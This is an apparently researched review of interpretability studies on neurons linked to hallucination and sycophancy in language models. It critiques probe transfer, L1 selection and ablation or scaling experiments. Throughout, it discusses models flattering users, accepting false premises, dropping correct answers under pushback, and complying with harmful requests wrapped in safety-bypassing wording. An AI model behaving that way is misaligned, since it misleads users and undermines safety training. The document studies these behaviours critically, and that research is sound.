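The classifiers averaged 0.783 on the dataset they were trained on and 0.563 on the others. The drop occurred in every model, ranging from 0.160 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.294 in Phi-3.5-mini, and model size made no clear difference. The code dataset lowers both averages because the classifiers hardly detect wrong answers about code, even after training on them. Without it, the averages are 0.82 and 0.59, so the drop doesn't depend on that dataset.

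Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different populations of hallucination neurons. They may be right, but they did not compare the neurons selected for different datasets. Their evidence is the fall in AUROC, and a classifier can also fail on a new dataset because the same neurons need different weights or because "hallucination" means something different there.

### Subject matter or answer format

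The six datasets differ in format as well as subject. Only the general-knowledge set, TriviaQA, asks for free text. In the other five, the model picks an option or a label, and a wrong choice counts as a hallucination. So when a classifier trained on trivia is tested on law or finance, the subject, the format and the kind of error all change.

The main exception in the table is that classifiers transferred fairly well between law and science, with averages of 0.698 and 0.722. In Mistral-7B they reached 0.873 and 0.845, while in the other four models the figures ranged from 0.58 to 0.75. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that legal and scientific questions draw on the same kind of logical reasoning. But these are also the only two multiple-choice datasets. If a model tends to pick option A on questions it can't answer correctly, a neuron that is active whenever the model writes "A" would predict errors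 in both law and science, but not in trivia.

Answer habits could also explain some of the results that were worse than chance. In 42 of the 150 transfers, the AUROC was below 0.5, so the classifier gave higher scores to right answers than to wrong ones. The lowest AUROC was 0.210, for a classifier trained on code and tested on morality in Nemotron-Mini-4B. Vaddi and Vaddi interpret this as active interference, in which neurons that mark errors in one domain mark correct answers in another.

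A neuron that simply tracks whether the model answers yes or no could produce the same pattern. For example, a model might answer two sets of 100 yes-or-no questions, each with 50 "yes" and 50 "no" questions. If its only errors were answering yes to 30 "no" questions in the first set and no to 30 "yes" questions in the second, a neuron active exactly when the model answers yes would have an AUROC of 0.64 as an error detector on the first set and 0.36 on the second, although it does the same thing in both. Vaddi and Vaddi don't report how often each model gave each label, so this simpler explanation remains untested.

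A score below chance can be a sign that two datasets share a signal. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) told a model to pretend to be dishonest, then labelled its true statements as lies, since the user expected false ones. A probe trained on those labels scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, apparently because it had learned the signal for ordinary truth with the sign reversed.

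The medical study helps to separate format from subject, because its questions are all medical but vary in format. In Llama-3.1-8B, Vankadaru and colleagues trained a classifier on one set of multiple-choice exam questions and got 0.76 on another exam set. Training on the second set and testing on the first gave 0.82. Classifiers trained on yes-or-no questions about research papers scored only 0.54 to 0.59 on the exams, so transfer can fail even when the subject stays the same. But format can't be the whole explanation, because the exam classifiers scored 0.61 to 0.86 on the research questions.

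Many of the figures in the six-dataset study are also imprecise, because the test sets held only 26 to 264 questions. The set of 26 is the morality test for Llama-3.1-8B, where the classifier trained on trivia scored 0.876 and the one trained on morality scored 0.805. On a set that small, a classifier no better than chance would score between about 0.27 and 0.73 in 95% of samples, even if half the answers were wrong, which is the split that gives the narrowest range. An appendix to the paper reports the within-dataset scores again, often with different values. For Llama-3.1-8B on finance, the main text gives 0.890 and the appendix 0.662, a difference as large as the average transfer gap.

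The averages are more trustworthy. The appendix figures average 0.79 within datasets, close to the 0.783 in the main text. Phi-3.5-mini's below-chance score of 0.256 from law to morality rests on 192 questions, too many for bad luck to be a plausible explanation. The study therefore shows that these classifiers don't work as general error detectors. That matters to anyone who wants to deploy one, but it is much weaker evidence about whether invented facts in law and in medicine involve different neurons.

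Vaddi and Vaddi also repeated the within-dataset tests after telling the models to think step by step. The average AUROC rose slightly, from 0.783 to 0.806. Across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, 18 scores rose, 6 fell, and 6 were identical under the two prompts. They attribute the identical scores to identical answers, but a different prompt should change the activations even when the answer stays the same, so reuse of saved data seems more likely.

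The largest rise was in Mistral-7B on trivia, from 0.824 to 0.995. A score that high suggests the classifier may have been detecting something easier than falsehood, such as long replies that never reach an answer and therefore fail the string match. In Llama-3.1-8B, the trivia score fell from 0.805 to 0.698. The number of neurons selected on trivia also changed, falling from 131 to 55 in Nemotron-Mini-4B and rising from 71 to 171 in Phi-3.5-mini. Vaddi and Vaddi infer that step-by-step prompting moves the signal to other neurons, but the changing counts are weak evidence for this because L1 selections vary even when the prompt stays the same.

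### Repeating the search on similar questions

Cavus and colleagues came closer to testing the neurons themselves. They ran the whole search separately on TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open in Gemma 3 4B and compared the resulting lists of neurons. All three datasets ask factual questions with open-ended answers, so their format varies much less than in the six-dataset study.

They measured overlap by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

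J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The Jaccard similarity of two lists is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. The TriviaQA search selected 10 neurons and the BioASQ search 8, with 4 on both lists. The two lists therefore contain 10 + 8 − 4 = 14 different neurons, and their similarity is 4/14, or 0.286. TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one neuron, for a similarity of 0.077. BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none, so no neuron was on all three lists.

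An overlap of 4 is small compared with 10, but far larger than expected by chance. Two random lists of those sizes, drawn from the model's 348,160 neurons, would share about 0.0002 neurons on average. Something about the two datasets therefore leads to some of the same neurons being selected.

Even on a single dataset, the method doesn't always select the same neurons. Cavus and colleagues resampled the training examples five times, repeated the selection each time and compared the lists. This table shows the result along with two further diagnostics. The TriviaQA row comes from a repeat run that selected ten neurons instead of the nine in their main result.

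| Question set | Neurons selected | Strongly correlated with an unselected neuron | Mean Jaccard between refits | Also top-ranked under an L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 1 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 2 |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0 |

Two lists of equal length with a Jaccard similarity of 0.47 share about 64% of their neurons, so roughly a third of the list changes when the examples change slightly. Vaddi and Vaddi got almost the same average similarity, 0.467, when they refit their classifiers with different random seeds. They took this moderate agreement as confirmation that the neurons reflect a real signal. The agreement does rule out pure noise, but anyone who repeats the procedure should expect a noticeably different list.

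The overlap between refits on the same dataset is the right baseline for judging overlap between datasets. TriviaQA and BioASQ overlap at 0.286, but refits on TriviaQA overlap with each other at only 0.47. The absence of a neuron common to all three datasets is therefore weaker evidence against shared neurons than it seems. If a neuron were equally useful on every dataset but each search had a 64% chance of selecting it, all three searches would find it only about a quarter of the time. The NQ-Open list also contained only four neurons and came from the weakest of the three probes.

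Jaccard figures depend on the settings too. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) used L1 selection to find neurons that distinguish AI-written text from human text. With 500 examples and the penalty strength the study eventually adopted, 15 repeated selections agreed perfectly, but only because none of them selected any neurons. Agreement varied with both the number of examples and the penalty strength, so 0.47 is not a fixed property of Gemma 3 4B.

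Cavus and colleagues also searched MedGemma 4B, a version of the same model with further medical training. Three neurons selected with TriviaQA in Gemma reappeared in MedGemma's BioASQ list, again far more than expected by chance. The TriviaQA search and both BioASQ searches selected neuron 4146 in layer 16, which Cavus and colleagues consider the best candidate for a stable unit.

In Gemma, the TriviaQA and NQ-Open searches selected neuron 3593 in layer 26. The BioASQ search selected it in MedGemma but not in Gemma. Medical training could have made this neuron newly relevant to biomedical questions. It seems at least as likely that Gemma contains other neurons that serve the same function, and that the BioASQ search happened to select one of those.

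### Why an L1 penalty chooses arbitrarily

Suppose that neurons A and B have exactly the same score x on every example. Their part of the classifier's weighted sum is

w_A x + w_B x = (w_A + w_B) x,

so the predictions depend only on the total of the two weights. Rosenberg (2018), in *Lasso, Ridge, and Elastic Net*, a set of lecture slides, works through a case in which the best total is 4. Whereas the L1 penalty depends on the absolute weights, an L2 penalty depends on their squares:

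| w_A | w_B | L1 cost | L2 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

All four rows make the same predictions. The L1 penalty is also the same for all four, so the software may put all the weight on A, all of it on B, or split it between them, depending on details such as the order in which it updates the weights. The L2 penalty is lowest when the neurons share the weight equally. In *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, Zou and Hastie (2005) proved that, for regression with squared errors and identical inputs, any strictly convex penalty (such as L2) forces equal weights, while the L1 solution is not unique. The same reasoning applies to the logistic classifiers in the neuron studies, because their predictions also depend only on the total weight on the identical neurons.

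Real neurons are never exact copies, so an L1 fit usually has a single best solution. But if A and B are nearly identical, a few examples can determine which one gets the weight, and a new sample can reverse the choice. If one has consistently larger scores, the L1 penalty favours it. That choice would be stable across refits, but it would reflect the size of the neuron's contributions, not any special connection with hallucination.

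For the last column of the diagnostic table, Cavus and colleagues refitted the classifier with an L2 penalty, ranked all the neurons by absolute weight and kept as many from the top as the L1 fit had selected. Only 3 of the 22 L1 neurons were among them. The overlap is small because the two penalties treat near-duplicate neurons differently. If 30 near-duplicates need a combined weight of 4, the L1 penalty may give all of it to one neuron, which then looks very important. The L2 penalty gives each about 0.13, so an unrelated neuron with a weight of 0.5 outranks all 30. Both classifiers could predict equally well, so a neuron's weight in either one is a poor guide to its importance in the language model.

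The correlations are the most direct evidence that such groups exist. Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with at least one neuron that the search had left out, and the strongest correlation was 0.973. With a few hundred examples, the largest correlation among 348,160 unrelated neurons would be roughly 0.3 if the scores were normally distributed, so these correlations are unlikely to be coincidental.

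A correlation of 0.7 is a fairly loose standard for calling two neurons interchangeable, however. It means that one neuron's score accounts for about half the variance of the other's. Zou and Hastie's own remedy for L1 selection, the elastic net, gives another way to see this. For two standardised inputs with correlation ρ and weights of the same sign, they showed that

|w_A − w_B| ≤ (c/λ₂) √(2(1 − ρ)),

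where λ₂ is the strength of the L2 part and c depends only on the labels. The square root is 0 for exact copies and 0.14 at a correlation of 0.99, but 0.77 at a correlation of 0.7. So even a penalty designed to share weight within groups may treat two neurons with a correlation of 0.7 quite differently.

Cavus and colleagues also don't report how many *unselected* neurons have a strongly correlated partner. If nearly all of them do, then finding partners for 19 of the 22 selected neurons reflects a general property of feed-forward layers. The contribution score itself may also create some of the correlation, since a drop in a layer's total output raises all its neurons' scores together. Neither possibility supports the claim that the selected neurons are unique, but it's unclear how well their partners could replace them. Training a probe on the partners alone would measure this.

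### How widely the signal is spread

The subset-size experiment by Vankadaru and colleagues bears on the same issue because it also tested randomly chosen neurons. Selected neurons lost their clear advantage in sets larger than about 50, and random sets had caught up by about 300. With 500 random neurons, all four models came within 0.007 of the best selected set. Performance peaked between 300 and 750 neurons and then declined.

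Random neurons can catch up even if each is individually almost useless. Suppose that a neuron's average score is d standard deviations higher on wrong answers than on right ones, and that its scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups. If k such neurons have independent noise, averaging them gives

AUROC = Φ(d√k / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With d = 0.1, a single neuron has an AUROC of 0.53 and would never make anyone's list. The average of 300 such neurons would reach 0.89. Real neurons share much of their noise, so the gain levels off sooner, and it levels off for selected neurons too. The two curves can therefore meet without every neuron being equally informative.

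Vankadaru and colleagues describe the signal as low-dimensional as well as spread out, because a single direction in activation space gave AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.79. For two of the medical models, this probably reflects the pooled question sets again. The direction scored 0.774 in Meditron-7B and 0.763 in PMC-LLaMA-7B, barely above the 0.770 and 0.758 expected from knowing only which set a question came from. In Llama-3.1-8B it scored 0.791, well above the figure for the question set, so in that model it seems to carry some information about errors.

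Vankadaru and colleagues also compared neurons at the end of the prompt with neurons at the first generated token. The lists of the 50 most predictive neurons at the two positions barely overlapped, with Jaccard similarities between 0.004 and 0.032. Yet the overall pattern of activity was similar. The top 500 neurons at each position scored 0.86 to 0.95 out of 1 on centred kernel alignment, which is high when examples that look alike in one set of neurons also look alike in the other. The researchers infer that the model carries one hallucination signal in changing sets of neurons. That is possible, but examples from four distinct question sets would form similar clusters in almost any 500 neurons, and the researchers give no score for random neurons as a comparison.

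*NeuroActiSep* (Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi, 2026) is an independent study that avoids the pooling problem. It ranked neurons in three models at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. It used 8,000 prompts per model from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts, and balanced right and wrong answers within each type of fact. To score each neuron, it subtracted the gate value from the activation, averaged the result separately over prompts that led to wrong and right answers, and multiplied the difference between the averages by the length of the neuron's output vector.

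With a budget of several thousand neurons, random sets were slightly *better* than the top-ranked ones:

| Neurons used on CounterFact | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Random | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| Bottom-ranked | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |

The bottom row shows that not every neuron carries the signal and that the ranking has some meaning. Some of the neurons in that row may vary very little, but neurons that did vary and still ranked in the lower half reached only 0.57 to 0.60. The top-ranked neurons probably did worse than random ones because they are redundant. Derogar Odolou and colleagues suggest that many highly ranked neurons in late layers carry overlapping information, and a random set would be more varied.

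They then kept the CounterFact ranking but fitted new weights on other questions, to test whether the ranking is still useful when the old weights no longer work. They compared sets of 4 to 256 selected neurons with random sets that had the same number of neurons in each layer. On TriviaQA, the selected neurons beat the random average in all three models at every size, most clearly in the smallest sets. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, they beat it with up to 64 neurons in Mistral and, only slightly, with up to 128 in Llama, but never in Qwen. The crossover near 50 neurons in the medical study is therefore not constant. Selection helps when building a very small detector, but how much it helps depends on the model and the questions.

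### How a signal can transfer when the neurons differ

Cavus and colleagues applied each of their three probes to the other two question sets with the weights unchanged. All six transfers gave AUROCs above 0.5, from 0.626 to 0.868. The most interesting pair is NQ-Open and BioASQ, whose lists had no neuron in common. The NQ-Open probe scored 0.809 on BioASQ, and the BioASQ probe scored 0.646 on NQ-Open. (The transfer scores come from separate runs, so the lists behind them may differ slightly.)

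These probes rank answers usefully, but the cut-off between "hallucinated" and "correct" often failed to carry over to another dataset. In three of the six transfers, including both between NQ-Open and BioASQ, balanced accuracy was between 0.50 and 0.54, which is close to guessing. A developer who used such a probe on new questions would at least have to reset the cut-off with some labelled answers. Refusals also count as wrong in all three datasets, so the probes may transfer partly because they detect refusals.

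Ying and colleagues provide a formula that explains how separate lists can agree. They trained probes on different kinds of true and false statement and compared the probes' weight vectors. The ordinary cosine between two vectors was only a moderate guide to how well a probe would transfer (R² = 0.56). A version that takes account of how the activations vary together predicted transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98):

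similarity(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv).

Here u and v are the weight vectors of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data. Ying and colleagues worked with the residual stream, but the formula applies to any linear probe. If u puts all its weight on neuron A and v puts all its weight on neuron B, the numerator is the covariance of A and B, the denominator is the product of their standard deviations, and the similarity is their correlation. If that correlation is 0.9, the probes have a similarity of 0.9 even though they share no neurons and their ordinary cosine is zero.

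Σ comes from the test data, so the same two probes can agree on one dataset and disagree on another. Suppose that neuron A is active on unfamiliar names and neuron B on unfamiliar dates. In trivia questions, obscure people tend to come with obscure dates, so the two neurons are active together and both predict wrong answers. When the task is to judge the sentiment of sentences about company earnings, A may still respond to unfamiliar company names, but those names don't make the sentiment harder to judge. A and B may no longer correlate with each other or with errors. Probes would then transfer well between trivia sets and poorly from trivia to finance, even if there were no separate neurons for financial hallucination.

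Results from the residual stream partly fit this account. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes on seven datasets in Qwen 2.5 7B. Probes for general factual questions, including TriviaQA and NQ-Open, transferred to each other, but probes for arithmetic and biology did not transfer well. L1 probes for TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared more than 30% of their dimensions, while most other pairs shared less than 15%. Overlap between dimensions means less here than it would between neurons, because the axes of the residual stream have no special role in the computation.

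The results conflict on biology, because the biology set is BioASQ, where Cavus and colleagues found their best transfer. The two studies used different models and probed activations at different places, but the difference in filtering may matter more. Cavus and colleagues kept only questions with ten right or ten wrong answers, which makes errors easier to detect on every dataset. Azizian and colleagues labelled single answers without that filter.

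Researchers still dispute whether unlike tasks share any signal. Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six tasks and tested them on the seventh, and performance dropped substantially. Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all their datasets together, and it did about as well on each as the best separate probe. They take this as proof that general truth directions exist, even where probes trained on one dataset fail on another. But they trained the joint probe on examples of every kind of statement they tested it on. When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on all seven tasks together, it did about as well as one made by adding the weights of seven separate probes. A probe that works on every task could therefore be a combination of narrow detectors, a possibility that Ying and colleagues also raise.

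## Scaling neurons up and down to test compliance

A classifier can detect false answers from neurons that don't help cause them. To find out what the H-Neurons do, Gao and colleagues scaled these neurons' activity up and down while a model was writing. They suspected that the neurons carry a general tendency to give users what they ask for. If so, turning them up should make a model accept false premises, give up right answers under pressure and go along with harmful requests, and turning them down should do the opposite. They report that compliance broadly rose and fell as predicted. But they didn't scale any other neurons for comparison, so several explanations remain open.

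### The scaling experiment

The experiment covered a smaller and a larger model from each of the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families. In each one, Gao and colleagues multiplied the activations of all the H-Neurons by the same factor α, from 0 (ablation) to 3. To justify treating α as a dial for a neuron's influence, they showed that its contribution score rises almost in proportion:

CETT_j(α) = α‖z_j w_j‖ / ‖h + (α − 1) z_j w_j‖ ≈ α CETT_j.

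The approximation works because a single neuron barely affects the length of the layer's output. If a neuron adds a vector of length 0.1 to an output of length 10, its score is 0.01. At α = 3, the vector's length is 0.3 and the output's length changes by at most 0.2, so the new score is between 0.029 and 0.031. The formula describes how much the neuron adds to the output, but the model's behaviour may not change in proportion.

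The range of α also extends further above 1, the value that leaves the model unchanged, than below it. Setting α to 0 changes each neuron's contribution by its full magnitude, while setting it to 3 changes it by twice that. If scaling damages the model, the damage should be worst at the top of the range.

### Four measures of compliance

FalseQA consists of questions with a false premise, like the one about cats' feathers. In the part of FaithEval that Gao and colleagues used, the model reads a passage containing invented facts and then answers a multiple-choice question about it. In the Sycophancy test, the model answers a question from one of five sets of maths, trivia and exam questions. The user says the answer seems wrong and asks whether the model is sure. The model replies, then gives a final answer. The fourth test has 390 requests that a safe model should refuse, with added wording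 meant to get around its safety training.

A garbled reply would affect the four scores differently:

| Test | What counts as compliance | Judge | Effect of a garbled reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | Answering without correcting the premise | GPT-4o | Probably counts as compliance |
| FaithEval | Choosing the option that the false passage supports | Fixed rules | Does not count |
| Sycophancy | Replacing a right answer with a wrong one | Fixed rules, then GPT-4o if they fail | Probably counts if the first answer was right |
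| Harmful requests | Giving harmful information | GPT-4o | Does not count |

FaithEval is an odd measure of *over*-compliance because it was designed to test whether models stay faithful to a passage even when the passage contradicts common knowledge. It scores as correct the same answers that Gao and colleagues count as over-compliant. Which view is right depends on the use. For example, a model that answers questions from a company's own documents should usually follow the documents over what it learned in training.

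### How much compliance changed

Gao and colleagues found that compliance generally rose with α on all four tests. The average slope was about 3.03 in the three smaller models (4 to 8 billion parameters) and about 2.40 in the three larger ones (24 to 70 billion). The paper gives no units for the slope, but it reports compliance in per cent, so the slope is probably in percentage points per unit of α. On that reading, raising α from 0 to 3 adds about 9 points in the smaller models and 7 in the larger ones. If the trend is linear, switching the neurons off completely lowers compliance by only 2 to 3 points from its normal level.

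That would be a small gain for a developer who wants a less compliant model. Gao and colleagues conclude that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough for effective control, and that the hard part is reducing hallucination while keeping the model helpful.

The experimenters also infer that larger models are more robust to this kind of interference, but a gap of 0.63 between two groups of three models is weak evidence. The groups also differ in the share of neurons scaled, which averaged about 0.16 per thousand in the smaller models and 0.07 in the larger ones. H-Neurons make up 0.35 per thousand of the neurons in Mistral-7B but only 0.01 per thousand in Mistral-Small and Llama-3.3-70B. The smaller models may therefore have changed more only because a larger share of their neurons was scaled.

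On FalseQA and the harmful requests, compliance in some models fluctuated or dipped at intermediate values of α instead of rising steadily. Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model, became more sycophantic at first and then less so as α increased. Gao and colleagues suggest that strong amplification may push the model's internal activity outside its normal range and so lower compliance unexpectedly. That is plausible, but the same disruption could presumably raise compliance too.

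### Whether a damaged model would give the same curves

Gao and colleagues used random neurons only as a baseline for detection. The methods describe no experiment that scales random neurons, and no test of general ability with the H-Neurons amplified (factors above 1), where damage is most likely. The closest test is a TriviaQA check with the H-Neurons suppressed, which they used to choose the set of neurons.

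Damage alone could produce some of these results. Suppose amplification garbles one reply in five and changes nothing else. If a model normally accepts 40% of false premises, its compliance rate on FalseQA would rise to 52%, because garbled replies don't correct the premise. A normal FaithEval score of 70% would fall to 56%, and a normal rate of 30% on harmful requests would fall to 24%.

Sycophancy is more complicated, because the paper's definition doesn't make clear whether the rate is a share of all questions or only of those the model first got right. In this invented example, the undamaged model gets 60% of questions right and then abandons a quarter of those answers. Garbled replies count as wrong:

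| Replies garbled | Right at first | Abandoned, as a share of right answers | Abandoned, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| 20% | 48% | 40% | 19% |
| 40% | 36% | 55% | 20% |
| 60% | 24% | 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 12% | 85% | 10% |

The last column rises and then falls, like the curve for Gemma 3 4B. It rises as the damaged model loses more of its right answers, and falls once it has few left to lose. The example does not involve deference to the user.

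However, garbling cannot explain a rise on FaithEval or on the harmful requests, since it would lower both scores. If suppression and amplification both damaged the model, they should also both move its score in the same direction, producing a peak or a dip at α = 1. A steady climb from α = 0 to α = 3 on either test is therefore good evidence against this crude kind of damage.

Milder damage is harder to exclude. A model with slightly impaired recall could still write fluently but miss false premises, follow the passage over its own memory and fail to defend a right answer. The obvious check is to scale random neurons that make similar contributions. Other groups have used random neurons as a control, but in experiments on false answers. Vaddi and Vaddi, and Vankadaru and colleagues, both point out that the main causal result for H-Neurons concerns over-compliance, so their findings don't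 show how scaling random neurons would affect it.

### Hallucination as a form of over-compliance

A common explanation of hallucination is that training and testing reward lucky guesses. Gao and colleagues see such guessing as a symptom of over-compliance, and compare it to the way people sometimes lie to be liked. If the H-Neurons contribute to over-compliance, scaling them should also affect other tasks in which pleasing the user conflicts with truth or safety. The way the neurons were chosen does not guarantee this result, because the search used trivia questions and included no examples of flattery or harmful requests.

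The search method makes the hypothesis harder to believe, though. Gao and colleagues left out refusals, so the model had given an answer in all 2,000 training replies. A neuron that simply drives the model to answer any question would have been about equally active for right and wrong answers, so selecting it would not have helped the classifier tell them apart.

The relevant neurons could be active only when a tendency to answer overrides a lack of knowledge, but neurons that track only the lack of knowledge would fit the same data. Amplifying such neurons might make the model behave as though it were unsure of its facts. It could then be reasonable for the model to accept the user's premise, rely on the passage and reconsider when challenged, so three of the four results would follow without any general tendency to comply.

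This makes the harmful requests especially important evidence, because being unsure of facts is not an obvious reason to help with something dangerous. However, they are also one of the two tests on which some models' curves fluctuated, which weakens this evidence for the hypothesis. A better search would compare invented answers with admissions of ignorance on equally obscure questions. The model lacks the knowledge in both cases but complies only when it invents an answer, so a neuron that separated the two would be a much stronger candidate for over-compliance.

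### Whether a single neuron predicts compliance

Gao and colleagues chose the neurons because they predict false answers, and then changed them as a group, so the H-Neurons work does not show that any single neuron predicts whether a model will comply with an instruction. To test that, they would have had to record one neuron's activity in the unmodified model on many prompts and check whether it was higher when the model complied.

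A group of neurons can affect how often a model complies even if none of them predicts when it will. Suppose ten neurons have an activation of 1 on every prompt, and each pushes the model slightly towards complying. Tripling their activations might raise the compliance rate from 40% to 50%. Each neuron would still have an AUROC of 0.5 as a predictor of compliance, because its activation doesn't vary between prompts.

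Prediction of this kind is possible using more of the network. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, recorded the residual stream of Llama-3-8B just before it answered users who had stated an opinion and asked whether it agreed. On topics left out of training, a probe predicted agreement with an AUROC of 0.81 at layer 8 and 0.72 at layer 24. However, each probe used the whole residual vector, which has thousands of entries, and agreeing with an opinion is only one kind of compliance. Steering at layer 24 also hardly changed the answers, even though the probe at that layer could predict agreement.

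### A few neurons behind agreement in a small model

The best evidence for individual neurons comes from a search that used their likely effect on the output. For sycophancy, Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, compared prompts containing a wrong premise with matching prompts containing a correct one. They scored each neuron by

importance_j = (d · w_j) × (change in z_j between the two prompts),

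where w_j is the neuron's output vector and d is the direction that raises the model's score for "No" relative to "Yes" as its first word. A neuron scores highly if it responds to the premise and its output favours one of those words over the other. The score is only an estimate, so they then set the top neurons to zero to see what happened.

In Qwen3.5-2B, zeroing a handful of the model's roughly 147,000 feed-forward neurons had large effects. The intact model corrected 14 of 16 wrong premises. It corrected 13 with the highest-ranked neuron zeroed, 9 with the top two zeroed, and 4 with the top five zeroed. Zeroing the third and fourth neurons made no further difference, nor did zeroing the sixth to tenth. These null results serve as a control, since they show that zeroing a highly ranked neuron does not always reduce corrections.

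The top two neurons also interacted. Zeroing one lost one correction and zeroing the other lost two, but zeroing both lost five. Assigning each neuron a fixed share of the behaviour would therefore be misleading.

Liu and colleagues repeated the test on five random halves of the 16 prompts and found no corrections with five neurons zeroed. This is hard to reconcile with the main result, in which 4 of the 16 prompts still got a correction. A random half should contain two of those four on average, so five halves in a row with none would be very unlikely. The exact steps may therefore be less reliable than the overall effect, which was strong in a larger test. On 200 prompts based on TruthfulQA, zeroing ten neurons reduced the share of false claims that the model corrected from 51.5% to zero.

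The same group of neurons had the opposite effect on pushback. When a user challenged a correct answer and suggested a wrong one, the intact model switched to the wrong answer on 11 of 30 questions, and the model with 20 neurons zeroed never switched. Doubling ten of the neurons raised the correction rate on the 200 prompts from 52% to 88%, but multiplying them by five made the text less coherent.

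In Qwen3.5-2B, turning these neurons down made the model accept more false premises but give in to pushback less often. This fits poorly with the over-compliance hypothesis, which treats both behaviours as expressions of one tendency and so predicts that turning the relevant neurons down should reduce both. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because these neurons are not the H-Neurons and Qwen was not among the six models, but the results show that the two behaviours don't always change in the same direction.

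Liu and colleagues propose that the neurons make the model second-guess whatever was just said. This would lead it to correct a user's false statement, but also to apologize unnecessarily after giving a right answer.

A simpler explanation may be that ablating these neurons just makes the model more likely to start with "Yes", since the search looked for neurons affecting the choice between "No" and "Yes". Starting with "Yes" means accepting the mistake when a user asks for confirmation that London is the capital of France, and defending the model's own answer when a user asks whether it is sure. The replies after the ablation fit this explanation. When challenged, the model said that yes, it was absolutely sure. When told that London is the capital of France, it began by agreeing and then explained that the capital is Paris. Its knowledge was intact, and the neurons seem to have mainly affected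 how the reply opened.

Testing the amplified model on *correct* premises would help to decide between these accounts. A model that had become better at detecting errors would still confirm that Paris is the capital of France, while one that had only become more biased towards answering "No" might deny it. The reported gains from amplification on new prompts all come from wrong premises, where such a bias could be mistaken for better error detection.

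The effect was also less concentrated in Qwen3-4B, a larger model. Zeroing 50 neurons lowered its rate of giving in from 60% to 16.7%, but it still hedged. Scaling ten neurons up by a factor of two raised corrections on the TruthfulQA prompts from 49% to 63%, a gain of 14 points compared with 36 in the smaller model.

Across nine models, the direction for sycophancy and the direction for refusing harmful requests had an average cosine of 0.37. This could reflect a shared tendency to comply, but it may only reflect similarities between the words used to build the directions. Liu and colleagues built each direction from the model's output weights for a few words, such as "No" and "Yes" for one and "Sorry" and "Sure" for the other. The cosine therefore doesn't establish that the same neurons control both behaviours.

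### Directions that weaken agreement in general

Buchan ran the missing kind of test on a steering direction in Llama-3-8B. For each of 25 topics, the model was given a user who held one view and, separately, a user who held the opposite view. It agreed with both sides about 93% of the time on topics such as cats or dogs and tea or coffee, which is a clear sign of sycophancy. It also agreed nine times in ten that books are better than films, which could look like sycophancy if only that side were tested, but it rejected the opposite view about as often, so it seems to have had a stable preference.

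The steering direction was the average activation before disagreement minus the average before agreement. Adding it cut agreement by 89% on the sycophantic topics. It also cut agreement with well-established facts, such as that the Earth is round, by 14% or 20%, depending on the calculation. Buchan would have missed this side effect by testing only false claims, such as that the Earth is flat, because the model almost never agreed with those even without steering.

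The direction was partly selective, because agreement with true statements started at about the same level as sycophantic agreement but fell much less. The size of the drop on a topic correlated with how readily the model had agreed with both sides of it (0.88 on the original topics and 0.84 on 12 new ones). Perhaps shallow agreement is easier to disturb, in which case a general push towards "no" could look like a remedy for sycophancy.

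This selectivity doesn't seem to come from the steering direction itself. Activations before sycophantic agreement and before factual agreement varied along largely different directions, which overlapped about half as much as those from random splits of the data. Yet the steering direction pointed equally towards both, so the intervention could not use this difference.

The H-Neurons experiment has the same one-sided design. Its pushback test counts only right answers that turn wrong, so a model that had stopped responding to any criticism would score perfectly. Running the test with users who correctly point out a mistake would show whether suppressing the neurons makes the model less responsive to all criticism or only to mistaken criticism. FaithEval could likewise be paired with true passages.

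### Instructions and the circuits behind sycophancy

An ordinary instruction doesn't conflict with truth or safety, but the model still has to carry it forward to the point where it acts on it. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, studied this in OLMo-2, a family of open models. They gave the model only a query, such as the name of an animal, and copied in residual-stream activations from the last token of an instruction, such as one asking whether the animal can fly. This often moved the right answer up the model's ranking, so the last token's position holds much of the information about the task.

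Copying two layers together usually helped more than the combined gains from copying each one alone. The measure could explain part of this, because the reciprocal of the answer's rank changes far more when the answer moves from tenth place to first than from hundredth to tenth. But the effect also appeared in the model's raw scores for the answer. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that testing components one at a time can underestimate a component that matters only when another is active. Similarly, a neuron that has no effect when scaled alone may still contribute alongside others, and the effect of scaling a group doesn't show what each neuron contributed.

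Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, examined whether steering for sycophancy acts through the same parts of the network that normally produce it. They told Qwen2.5-7B either to be sycophantic or not to be, and derived steering directions from the difference. They then traced both the connections that set the model's position along a direction and those that carry the direction's effect to the output.

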